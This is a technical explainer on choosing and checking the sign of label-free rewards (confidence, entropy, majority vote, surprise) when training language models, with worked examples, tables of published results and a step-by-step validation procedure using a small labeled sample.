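Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%. The values of $2a-1$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the three covariances are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. From the covariances alone, we can calculate $0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64$, which is the square of the first value. The first value is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, and the accuracies are either 90%, 80% and 60% or 10%, 20% and 40%. Both sets fit the covariances exactly, although the best classifier in the first set is the worst in the second.

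Parisi and colleagues determine the sign by assuming that most of the classifiers beat chance. This assumption is often safe when the classifiers come from separate teams that tested them on labeled data, but it is less helpful for a majority vote among one model's samples. All the voters have the same accuracy on a given question, so if the model has a misconception, most of them will be wrong.

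### Seeking and avoiding surprise

Some methods for training agents in games and simulated worlds appear to choose a sign without labels. Their signal is surprise, which is how unlikely the agent's current state is given what it has seen before. Surprise about states differs from a language model's uncertainty about its next token, but the choice between maximizing and minimizing is the same.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for avoiding surprise. At each step the reward is

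$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the new state and $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ is a model of the states seen so far in the episode. Familiar states earn more. In Tetris, an unskilled player lets the pieces pile up into ever-changing shapes, so the way to keep the board familiar is to clear rows. The agent learned to play almost perfectly without seeing the score. Agents rewarded for novelty made more and more varied piles, and their scores got worse.

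In a maze where nothing moves, an agent can avoid surprise by standing still. This is known as the dark room problem. Seeking surprise makes the agent explore the maze but leads to the noisy television problem. A screen of random static never becomes predictable, so an agent that seeks surprise may watch it forever. The machine studied by Viteri and colleagues has such a screen, which shows random digits and colors, and the agent can keep it on only by skipping the informative action at startup. They proved that for two standard surprise rewards, the best policies always skip that action, even though the agent already knows the rule behind the randomness and has nothing to learn from the screen.

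Berseth and colleagues suggest a way to predict which environments suit their method. For one agent that seeks novelty and another that avoids surprise, they measure how much higher or lower the entropy of the visited states is than for a random agent. If the two differences add up to well below zero, avoiding surprise should lead to useful behavior.

| Game | Change when seeking novelty | Change when avoiding surprise | Sum |
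|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (a Doom scenario) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

These numbers require no access to the score. They do require the belief that the harder change to make is the more useful one.

### Letting a bandit choose

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) automated this choice in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their Surprise-Adaptive agent chooses whether to seek or avoid surprise using a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards.

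Before training, the team runs a random agent and measures the entropy of the states it visits, $H_{\text{rand}}$. At the start of each episode, the bandit chooses the option with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the option's average payoff so far, $N(a)$ is how often the bandit has chosen it, $t$ counts the choices, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The second term is large for an option the bandit has rarely tried. The agent then trains for one episode with the chosen sign, and the bandit receives the payoff

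$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the states in that episode. Suppose the random agent's entropy is 10. If seeking surprise raises it to 11 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 4, the payoffs are 0.1 and 0.6, and the bandit will settle on avoiding surprise. The reasoning is that a random agent has no control over its surroundings, so an agent that departs far from it in either direction must have some.

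The method often chose well. In the maze, it sought surprise and found the goal. In Tetris, it avoided surprise and survived to the end of the episode. It scored about as well in a simplified version of the Atari game Freeway as an agent trained on the real score. But in simplified versions of Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, an agent trained on the score ended with about the same entropy as a random one, so the difference in entropy from a random agent was a poor measure of how well an agent played.

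The clearest failure came in a game where the agent earns a point for each butterfly it catches. Butterflies move at random, so catching them lowers entropy and avoiding them keeps it high. Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies on a large map:

| Density of butterflies | What the bandit chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high | Seeking surprise | The agent avoided butterflies and scored badly |
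| Low or medium | Switched between the two | No settled strategy |
| Very low | Avoiding surprise | The agent caught almost all the butterflies |

When butterflies are everywhere, a random agent bumps into many of them, so an agent differs from a random one by dodging them. The bandit's choice changed with the density of butterflies, even though the task stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the agent earns high rewards in all the purpose-built environments.

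The butterfly game also illustrates the two-worlds argument. Its designers could have given a point for every butterfly left alone. The states, the entropies and the bandit's choices would have been the same, and the agent would have done well at high density and badly at very low density. The bandit finds the direction in which the agent has more influence, which is the right direction only if we assume that influence is good.

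That assumption can fail even when control is the explicit goal. Viteri and colleagues also analyzed empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much its actions can affect what it observes later. On their machine, the buttons change the digit on the random screen, so a policy earns the highest long-run average reward exactly when it never chooses the informative action.

Using this payoff unchanged for a language model would cause another problem. Token entropy cannot fall below zero, so lowering it can never earn a payoff above 1, while raising it can earn much more. If a model starts with an average entropy of 0.5, lowering it to 0.05 gives 0.9 and raising it to 3 gives 5. The bandit would therefore choose the negative sign for a model that is already confident. At an entropy of 3, the text would probably be close to nonsense.

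### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose a measure that looks like a label-free test of whether a model is more often correct when it is more confident. They train the model with the majority-vote reward and record the step at which "Reward Accuracy" falls below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, this happened between steps 14 and 195. Models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that ordinary training, and they state that it requires no ground-truth labels.

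The paper's appendix defines Reward Accuracy as

$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{mv}}(y_{i,j}) = r_{\text{gt}}(y_{i,j})\big]$$

for $M$ prompts with $N$ responses each. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the majority-vote reward $r_{\text{mv}}$ equals the ground-truth reward $r_{\text{gt}}$, and $r_{\text{gt}}$ is 1 when the response matches the true answer. So the training needs no labels, but the measurement does. At 32 problems per step, following the most stable model to its collapse at step 195 takes answers to as many as 6,240 problems. A sample of them might be enough, but zero would not.

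Agreement among responses cannot replace the missing labels. The majority-vote reward rose in both of He and colleagues' runs on 32 problems, but the true success rate stayed high only in the run on randomly chosen problems, not in the one on problems whose majority answer was wrong. Severe collapse may still be visible without labels, for example when a model repeats itself endlessly, but a model whose responses agree on a plausible wrong answer shows no such sign.

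The choice of sign for IRIS also indirectly relied in part on human judgments, although the reward itself contains none. Chen and colleagues chose and tested the negative sign with outside scoring models, one of which predicts human preferences.

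## How to check the sign before and during training

Unlabeled data alone cannot determine the sign, so checking it requires some labels. A few hundred labeled prompts are often enough, whereas ordinary training uses thousands. The table lists seven steps in order. Most have a published precedent, but the sequence as a whole is inferred from the evidence.

| Step | Fault it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
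| 1. Measure within-group concordance on labeled responses | A wrong sign or an uninformative signal | Published practice |
| 2. Test for confounds | A signal that follows length or simplicity | Published for image complexity; inferred for text |
| 3. Split the results by task, difficulty and language | A sign that is right for only some prompts | Published for confidence scores; inferred for rewards |
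| 4. Run short pilots with both signs and a random reward | A gain that has nothing to do with the signal | Each kind of run is published; the combination is inferred |
| 5. Repeat the labeled check during training | A correct sign that stops being correct | Inferred |
| 6. Watch length, repetition and entropy | The early stages of collapse | Published practice |
| 7. Set a stopping rule in advance | Damage that later training cannot repair | Inferred |

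### Concordance on a labeled sample

The developer first holds some prompts out of training that resemble the training prompts. The model writes a group of responses to each one, with the temperature, length limit and prompt format that training will use. The developer scores the responses with the actual reward code, marks each as right or wrong, and computes the within-group concordance. In mathematics, the developer needs only one known answer to mark a whole group.

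The choice of prompts and settings can affect the result of the check. The confidence score that *CANDOR* examined ranked pictures slightly better on training prompts with training settings than on test prompts. Running the check with the real reward code also guards against a flipped minus sign like the one at OpenAI.

For text, *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) introduced the same measure under the name "within-question discrimination". The paper compared four ways of getting a confidence score from nine models, and its results show that good calibration can't replace this check. A yes-or-no statement of confidence had the smallest calibration error (the gap between confidence and actual accuracy), but it ranked the correct response higher in only 52.2% of pairs. The probability the model gave to the word "True" when judging its own answer had six times the calibration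 error but ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly.

### Why pooling the prompts misleads

Pooling labeled responses from different prompts to check whether confident ones are more often correct can give the wrong sign. Suppose a model writes eight responses to an easy prompt and eight to a hard one. On the easy prompt, the seven correct responses have confidence scores from 20 to 26 and the wrong one scores 27. On the hard prompt, the only correct response scores 10 and the seven wrong ones score from 11 to 17. In the pooled data, confident responses are more often correct, but within each prompt, every correct response scores lower than every wrong one.

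| Correct response from | Wrong response from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | Easy prompt | 7 | 0 |
| Hard prompt | Hard prompt | 7 | 0 |
| Easy prompt | Hard prompt | 49 | 49 |
| Hard prompt | Easy prompt | 1 | 0 |
| All | All | 64 | 49 |

The pooled concordance is 49/64, or 0.77, which seems to favor the positive sign. But the within-group concordance is 0, so GRPO with the positive sign would push the model toward wrong answers on both prompts.

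Real data can behave the same way. Bao and colleagues found that uncertainty signals track a problem's difficulty even among problems the model answered correctly. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compared pooled and within-question concordance for five models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. On average, 99% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong response came from different questions, so the pooled figure measured almost nothing about responses to the same question.

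| Model | Self-certainty, pooled | Self-certainty, same question | Low entropy, pooled | Low entropy, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.862 | 0.632 | 0.736 | 0.482 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.844 | 0.642 | 0.737 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.835 | 0.618 | 0.833 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.760 | 0.501 | 0.588 | 0.422 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.639 | 0.513 |

Their self-certainty measure uses only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Every pooled figure supports the positive sign. Within questions, self-certainty is useful for three of the models and close to chance for the other two. Low entropy is useful for only one model, and for Gemma 4 26B it supports the opposite sign.

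The result for Gemma 4 26B depends partly on the weighting. The table counts every pair equally, so questions with an even mix of right and wrong responses count most. Weighting every question equally instead raises the figure from 0.422 to 0.482. Counting pairs equally is closer to what GRPO does. If a share $p$ of a group's responses is correct, the number of pairs is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and so is the group's effect on accuracy in the idealized update described earlier. But it isn't safe to train on a sign that depends on the weighting.

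Concordance also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose two correct responses score 11 and 12 and three wrong ones score 10, 10 and 40. Concordance is 4/6, or 0.67, but the positive sign gives the correct responses advantages of −0.48 and −0.39, while the wrong response that scored 40 gets +2.00. It is therefore also worth checking that correct responses get higher advantages on average than wrong ones. Replacing scores with ranks, as VIGOR does, reduces the problem.

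A reward of 0 or 1 has no such gaps. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO with rewards that are sometimes wrong. The direction of learning depends only on

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of correct responses that get the reward and FPR is the share of wrong ones that do. Accuracy rises if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. Counting ties as half, the concordance of such a reward is $(1+J)/2$, so their boundary at $J=0$ is the same as a concordance of 0.5. They found the predicted boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards.

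### How many labels the check needs

Even a useless signal will have a concordance a little above or below 0.5 in a small sample. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, has a formula for the sample size needed to tell a proportion from a fixed value. For telling a concordance of $C$ from chance, it becomes

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{C(1-C)}}{C-0.5}\right)^2$$

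The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, so a useless signal passes the test one time in 20. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so a signal with true concordance $C$ passes four times in five.

| True concordance | Independent pairs | With the handbook's correction for whole numbers | If either sign could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37 | 42 | 47 |
| 0.60 | 153 | 163 | 194 |
| 0.55 | 616 | 636 | 783 |

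The first two columns of sample sizes are for a developer who has already decided which sign to test. The last column is for a developer who would accept whichever sign the data favor. This requires two tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so 1.960 replaces 1.645. The table also applies to a reversed signal, with 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 in place of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55.

These figures assume independent pairs, but pairs from the same prompt are not independent because they share responses. A group with four correct and four wrong responses has 16 pairs, and a single wrong response with a very high score puts four of them in the wrong order. If the scores were random, the 16 pairs would be about as informative as 5.3 independent ones. A group with seven correct responses and one wrong one has seven pairs, equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones.

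The simplest remedy is to draw one pair at random from each prompt. Keeping all the pairs and resampling whole prompts wastes less data, and Zhou and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals this way. The developer draws the same number of prompts with replacement, recomputes the concordance, and repeats this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the results are at or below 0.5, the signal passes. Resampling prompts also allows for a signal that works on some prompts and fails on others.

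Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong have no pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If a model is right 90% of the time on every prompt, 43% of its groups of eight will be all correct, and finding 153 mixed groups will take about 270 prompts. Zhou and colleagues had to leave out 425 of their 1,290 groups for this reason.

Those groups still affect a run that rewards confidence. With majority voting, a group whose answers all agree has no effect on training. But eight correct solutions usually have eight different self-certainty scores, and GRPO will reinforce the highest-scoring ones. Concordance doesn't measure what the model learns from such a group, which is one reason to check for confounds directly.

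### Confounds and subgroups

Length is the first confound to test in text. Suppose a signal ranks 130 of 200 pairs correctly, for a concordance of 0.65. In 120 of the pairs, the two responses differ substantially in length, and the signal ranks 90 of those correctly. It ranks only 40 of the other 80 pairs correctly, where the lengths are similar. That is chance, so the signal probably depends on length.

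*CANDOR* did the equivalent for images by statistically removing the effect of file size before computing the concordance. The same approach works for length, repetition or any other property that is easy to measure.

Formatting is another possible confound. Zhou and colleagues found that models are more certain when they write digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation than when they write words. A response full of equations can therefore score higher than one that explains the same steps in words. Giving words, digits, symbols and punctuation equal weight improved the within-question ranking for four of the five models, but by at most about 0.02.

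The next step is to compute the concordance separately for different kinds of prompts. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), the pooled concordance between confidence and correctness was 0.781 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On the harder MedXpertQA, confidence no longer reliably ranked correct answers above wrong ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the concordance was 0.408, so its wrong answers tended to be the more confident ones. These figures compare answers to different questions, so they don't give the right sign for GRPO, but they show that a result from easier questions may not carry over to harder ones.

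With majority voting, it is natural to divide the prompts by how much the sampled answers agree. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each MATH500 problem. Answers that appeared very often were mostly right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either. A developer might find that the positive sign is safe only above a certain level of agreement, and train only on prompts above that level.

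Language needs a separate check because models sometimes switch languages mid-response. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers across every pairing of six question and six response languages. If a model is simply more confident in English, training on a group with both English and Korean responses could teach it to stop writing Korean.

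Each subgroup needs enough pairs of its own. Testing 20 subgroups at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average, so it is best to choose the subgroups before seeing the results.

### Pilots with both signs and a random reward

A good concordance suggests that the first updates will help on prompts like those in the sample. A short training run also tests effects that concordance doesn't measure, such as how learning from one prompt changes the answers to another.

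The pilot needs at least three runs that start from the same model and differ only in the reward. One uses the positive sign, one the negative sign and one a random reward. A good way to make the random reward is to shuffle the real scores among the responses in each group, which keeps the spread of the scores but removes any connection between a response and its score.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) shows why the random run is necessary. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of five rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH500.

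| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | A most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers raised accuracy almost as much as rewarding right ones, so the reward for wrong answers would seem to have the correct sign if we looked only at its gain. The majority vote gained 27.1 points, but that was only 5.7 points more than the coin toss.

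Part of the explanation is that the model already wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 responses before training. It could not run the code, but those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the flawed rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90% or more.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. GRPO typically stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by about 20%, and stops discouraging it after a similar fall. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, so clipping sometimes blocks its decreases but never its increases. On balance, random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Chen et al. (2026) likewise found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident,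 but that lowering entropy is not enough by itself to improve the model. Confidence and accuracy can therefore rise together even when training doesn't reward confidence.

Other researchers dispute the role of clipping. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the debate and describes it as unresolved. One rival explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and incorrect rewards and found that they helped the Qwen model but not Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in the newer Qwen3-8B.

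Whichever explanation is right, the pilot should use test questions written after the model's training data was collected. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models in Shao and colleagues' experiments, the rewards other than the one based on true answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and they advise testing new rewards on several model families. However, random rewards can sometimes produce large gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that they raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training "questions" were random tokens after an instruction to solve a math problem. The safest control is a random-reward run on the model the developer intends to train.

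Better prompting can also explain a gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) makes this comparison for a small model on GSM8K. The model scored 18.3% with three worked examples in its prompt and 44.4% after 80 steps of training on true answers. Training with a reward for format alone produced about a third of that gain.

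The comparison between the three runs is more informative than any one of them:

| Positive sign | Negative sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Better than random | Worse than random | The positive sign is right, at least at first |
| Worse than random | Better than random | The negative sign is right, at least at first |
| About the same as random | About the same as random | Any gain comes from something other than the signal |
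| Worse than random | Worse than random | Each sign probably rewards a harmful confound, such as terseness or rambling |
| Better than random | Better than random | Unclear; the random run may have been unlucky |

Small differences in accuracy between runs are weak evidence. At 70% accuracy on 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points for one score and about 3 for the difference between two independent scores. At 30% accuracy on the 30 questions of one year's AIME, the standard error of one score is more than 8 points if the model answers each question once. Scoring the runs on the same questions and repeating each run with different random seeds make the comparison more reliable. The pilot should also record accuracy every few steps, because the accuracy of some base models begins to fall after only about 20 steps.

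### Checks during training

A pilot cannot show how long the sign will stay correct. Rad and colleagues note that the two error rates behind $J$ may drift as the model and the reward change together, so their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. The labeled check therefore has to continue during the main run, with new responses from the current model. Rescoring the original responses as well helps to show why the concordance has changed. In mathematics, these repeated checks take computing time but need no new labels, because the same reference answers can be used to grade responses from every checkpoint.

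This check needs prompts that are not used in training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming rewards based on tests that some wrong programs could pass. The reward overstated performance on the tasks the model had trained on, while the effect on new tasks stayed within a limit the study had set in advance. The paper concludes that reward quality should be checked on tasks the model has not trained on. It also warns against relying on averages, because nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in a predictable set of tasks.

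Some warning signs need no labels. Besides the sharp fall in response length described earlier, Jin and colleagues tracked several others in their programming experiments:

| Measure | Near the start | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Test-case reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|

| Average negative log-probability per token | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
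| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The test-case run shows what healthy training looked like for this model. Its responses there also became somewhat shorter and more confident, but the changes were far smaller. A threshold is hard to set without such a run. A sharp fall in length is not always bad, since TTRL's accuracy gains on easy problems came with much shorter responses. A large change in either measure is therefore a better reason to run a labeled check immediately than to stop training.

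Developers should set the stopping rule before training starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. For example, they could test the model every 10 steps on 300 held-out prompts. They would stop training and return to the best checkpoint if accuracy is at least 3 points below its best in two consecutive tests, or if concordance is clearly below 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how noisy the test is and how fast the model gets worse. Frequent testing matters because the damage can become hard to undo. Jin and colleagues recommend using confidence rewards only early in training, with a moderate number of samples per prompt and a high temperature.

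Picking the best of many checkpoints also picks the luckiest, so the final accuracy figure needs a separate test set.

### Tasks with no answer key

For a poem, a summary or a piece of advice, people can compare two responses to the same prompt without knowing which one scored higher. Concordance is then the share of pairs where the signal agrees with their choice. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* includes a small study of this type, although its questions had known answers. Two doctoral students looked for faulty reasoning in 90 responses without seeing the correct answers or the model's confidence. They found it in 67% of the low-confidence responses and 33% of the high-confidence ones.

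Human mistakes pull the measured concordance toward 0.5. If people pick the better response with probability $a$, and their mistakes have nothing to do with the signal, the measured value is

$$C_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (2a-1)(C-0.5)$$

If the true concordance is 0.70 and people are right 80% of the time, the measured concordance is 0.62. Telling that from chance takes 106 independent pairs, instead of the 37 needed if people were always right. The sign stays correct as long as people are right more than half the time. But if both they and the signal tend to prefer longer or more polished responses, their mistakes will make the signal look better than it is. Where variety matters, as in creative writing, people should compare whole sets of responses, because comparing single poems cannot show that a model keeps writing the same one.

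Other tasks have a true answer that is known only later. Ten forecasts of the same election can all be scored after the vote, so they form an ordinary group. Business advice is harder to check, because the client follows only one recommendation and nobody learns how the others would have turned out. The developer can then compare outcomes only across prompts, which brings back the problem with pooling. Late results may also no longer apply to the current model, because further training may have changed it since it wrote the responses.

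The easiest substitute to get is a simpler task with known answers, such as textbook exercises in place of open research questions. This assumes that the sign carries over to the real task, and the reversal on the harder medical questions is a reason to doubt that. Testing on several sets of increasing difficulty makes the assumption easier to judge. If concordance falls from 0.70 to 0.60 to 0.52 as the questions get harder, there is little reason to expect the sign to stay positive on even harder ones. If concordance stays level, the sign is more likely to hold, though the real task could still differ in some other way. By the two-worlds argument, no amount of unlabeled data from the real task can remove that doubt.

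### Anchoring confidence with a few labels

A small set of labels can also be used in training. *Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind AdaDEM) introduces HyTuning, a method for fields where labels are scarce and confident mistakes are harmful. Its main experiments, in cybersecurity, combine 100 worked solutions with 3,000 unlabeled questions. The model learns to imitate the solutions and to maximize a self-certainty reward.

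On the questions with solutions, HyTuning decides how much to trust each response's confidence by checking whether its reasoning makes the final answer more likely. If $\hat y$ is the final answer and $o_{\le t}$ is the first $t$ of $T$ reasoning steps, the measure is

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\ \log p(\hat y \mid q, o_{\le t}) - \log p(\hat y \mid q, o_{\le t-1})\big)$$

Suppose the answer's log-probability is −3 before any reasoning and −2, −2.5 and −0.5 after each of three steps. The increases are 1, 0 and 2, so $P = 1$. A response that was sure of its answer from the beginning and never became surer has $P = 0$. HyTuning converts $P$ into a weight

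$$w = \alpha\,(1 - e^{-\tau P})$$

where $\alpha$ is at most 1 and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight rises. The self-certainty objective gets weight $w$ and imitation of the worked solution gets $1-w$. In a blind evaluation by four experts, poorly supported reasoning was concentrated among responses with low $P$, but a high $P$ did not guarantee good reasoning.

With Qwen2.5-3B, the average accuracy on three cybersecurity tests and MMLU was:

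| Method | Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 39.8% |
| Imitation only | 100 worked solutions | 47.8% |
| GRPO with true answers | 100 labeled questions | 49.2% |
| Intuitor | 3,000 unlabeled questions | 49.4% |
| HyTuning | Both sets | 54.1% |
| GRPO with true answers | The full labeled set, about 30 times larger | 57.0% |

A version of HyTuning trained on financial data averaged 42.7% on two finance tests, compared with 34.4% for Intuitor and 17.3% for imitation alone. HyTuning's most confident answers also included fewer mistakes than Intuitor's, but four of its 25 most confident answers on one 500-question cybersecurity test were wrong.

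Adding a few labels to a confidence reward does not automatically make it safer, because the result depends on how the two are combined. When Ma and colleagues gave fixed, equal weights to the confidence reward and to imitation of worked solutions, average accuracy was lower than when they removed the imitation.

HyTuning also cannot correct a wrong sign. Its weight $w$ is never negative, so the method can give confidence no reward but cannot penalize it. Grandvalet and Bengio placed the same restriction on their entropy term. HyTuning rewards self-certainty without any check in nearly all of its training on the unlabeled questions.

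A developer with 100 labeled prompts could first use them to measure concordance. With eight responses per prompt, if half of the groups contain both right and wrong responses, the prompts provide as much information as roughly 120 to 270 independent pairs, which is about enough to tell a concordance of 0.60 from chance. The developer can then train on some of the labeled prompts but must hold out the rest, because a prompt that the model has trained on is no longer a fair test of the sign.
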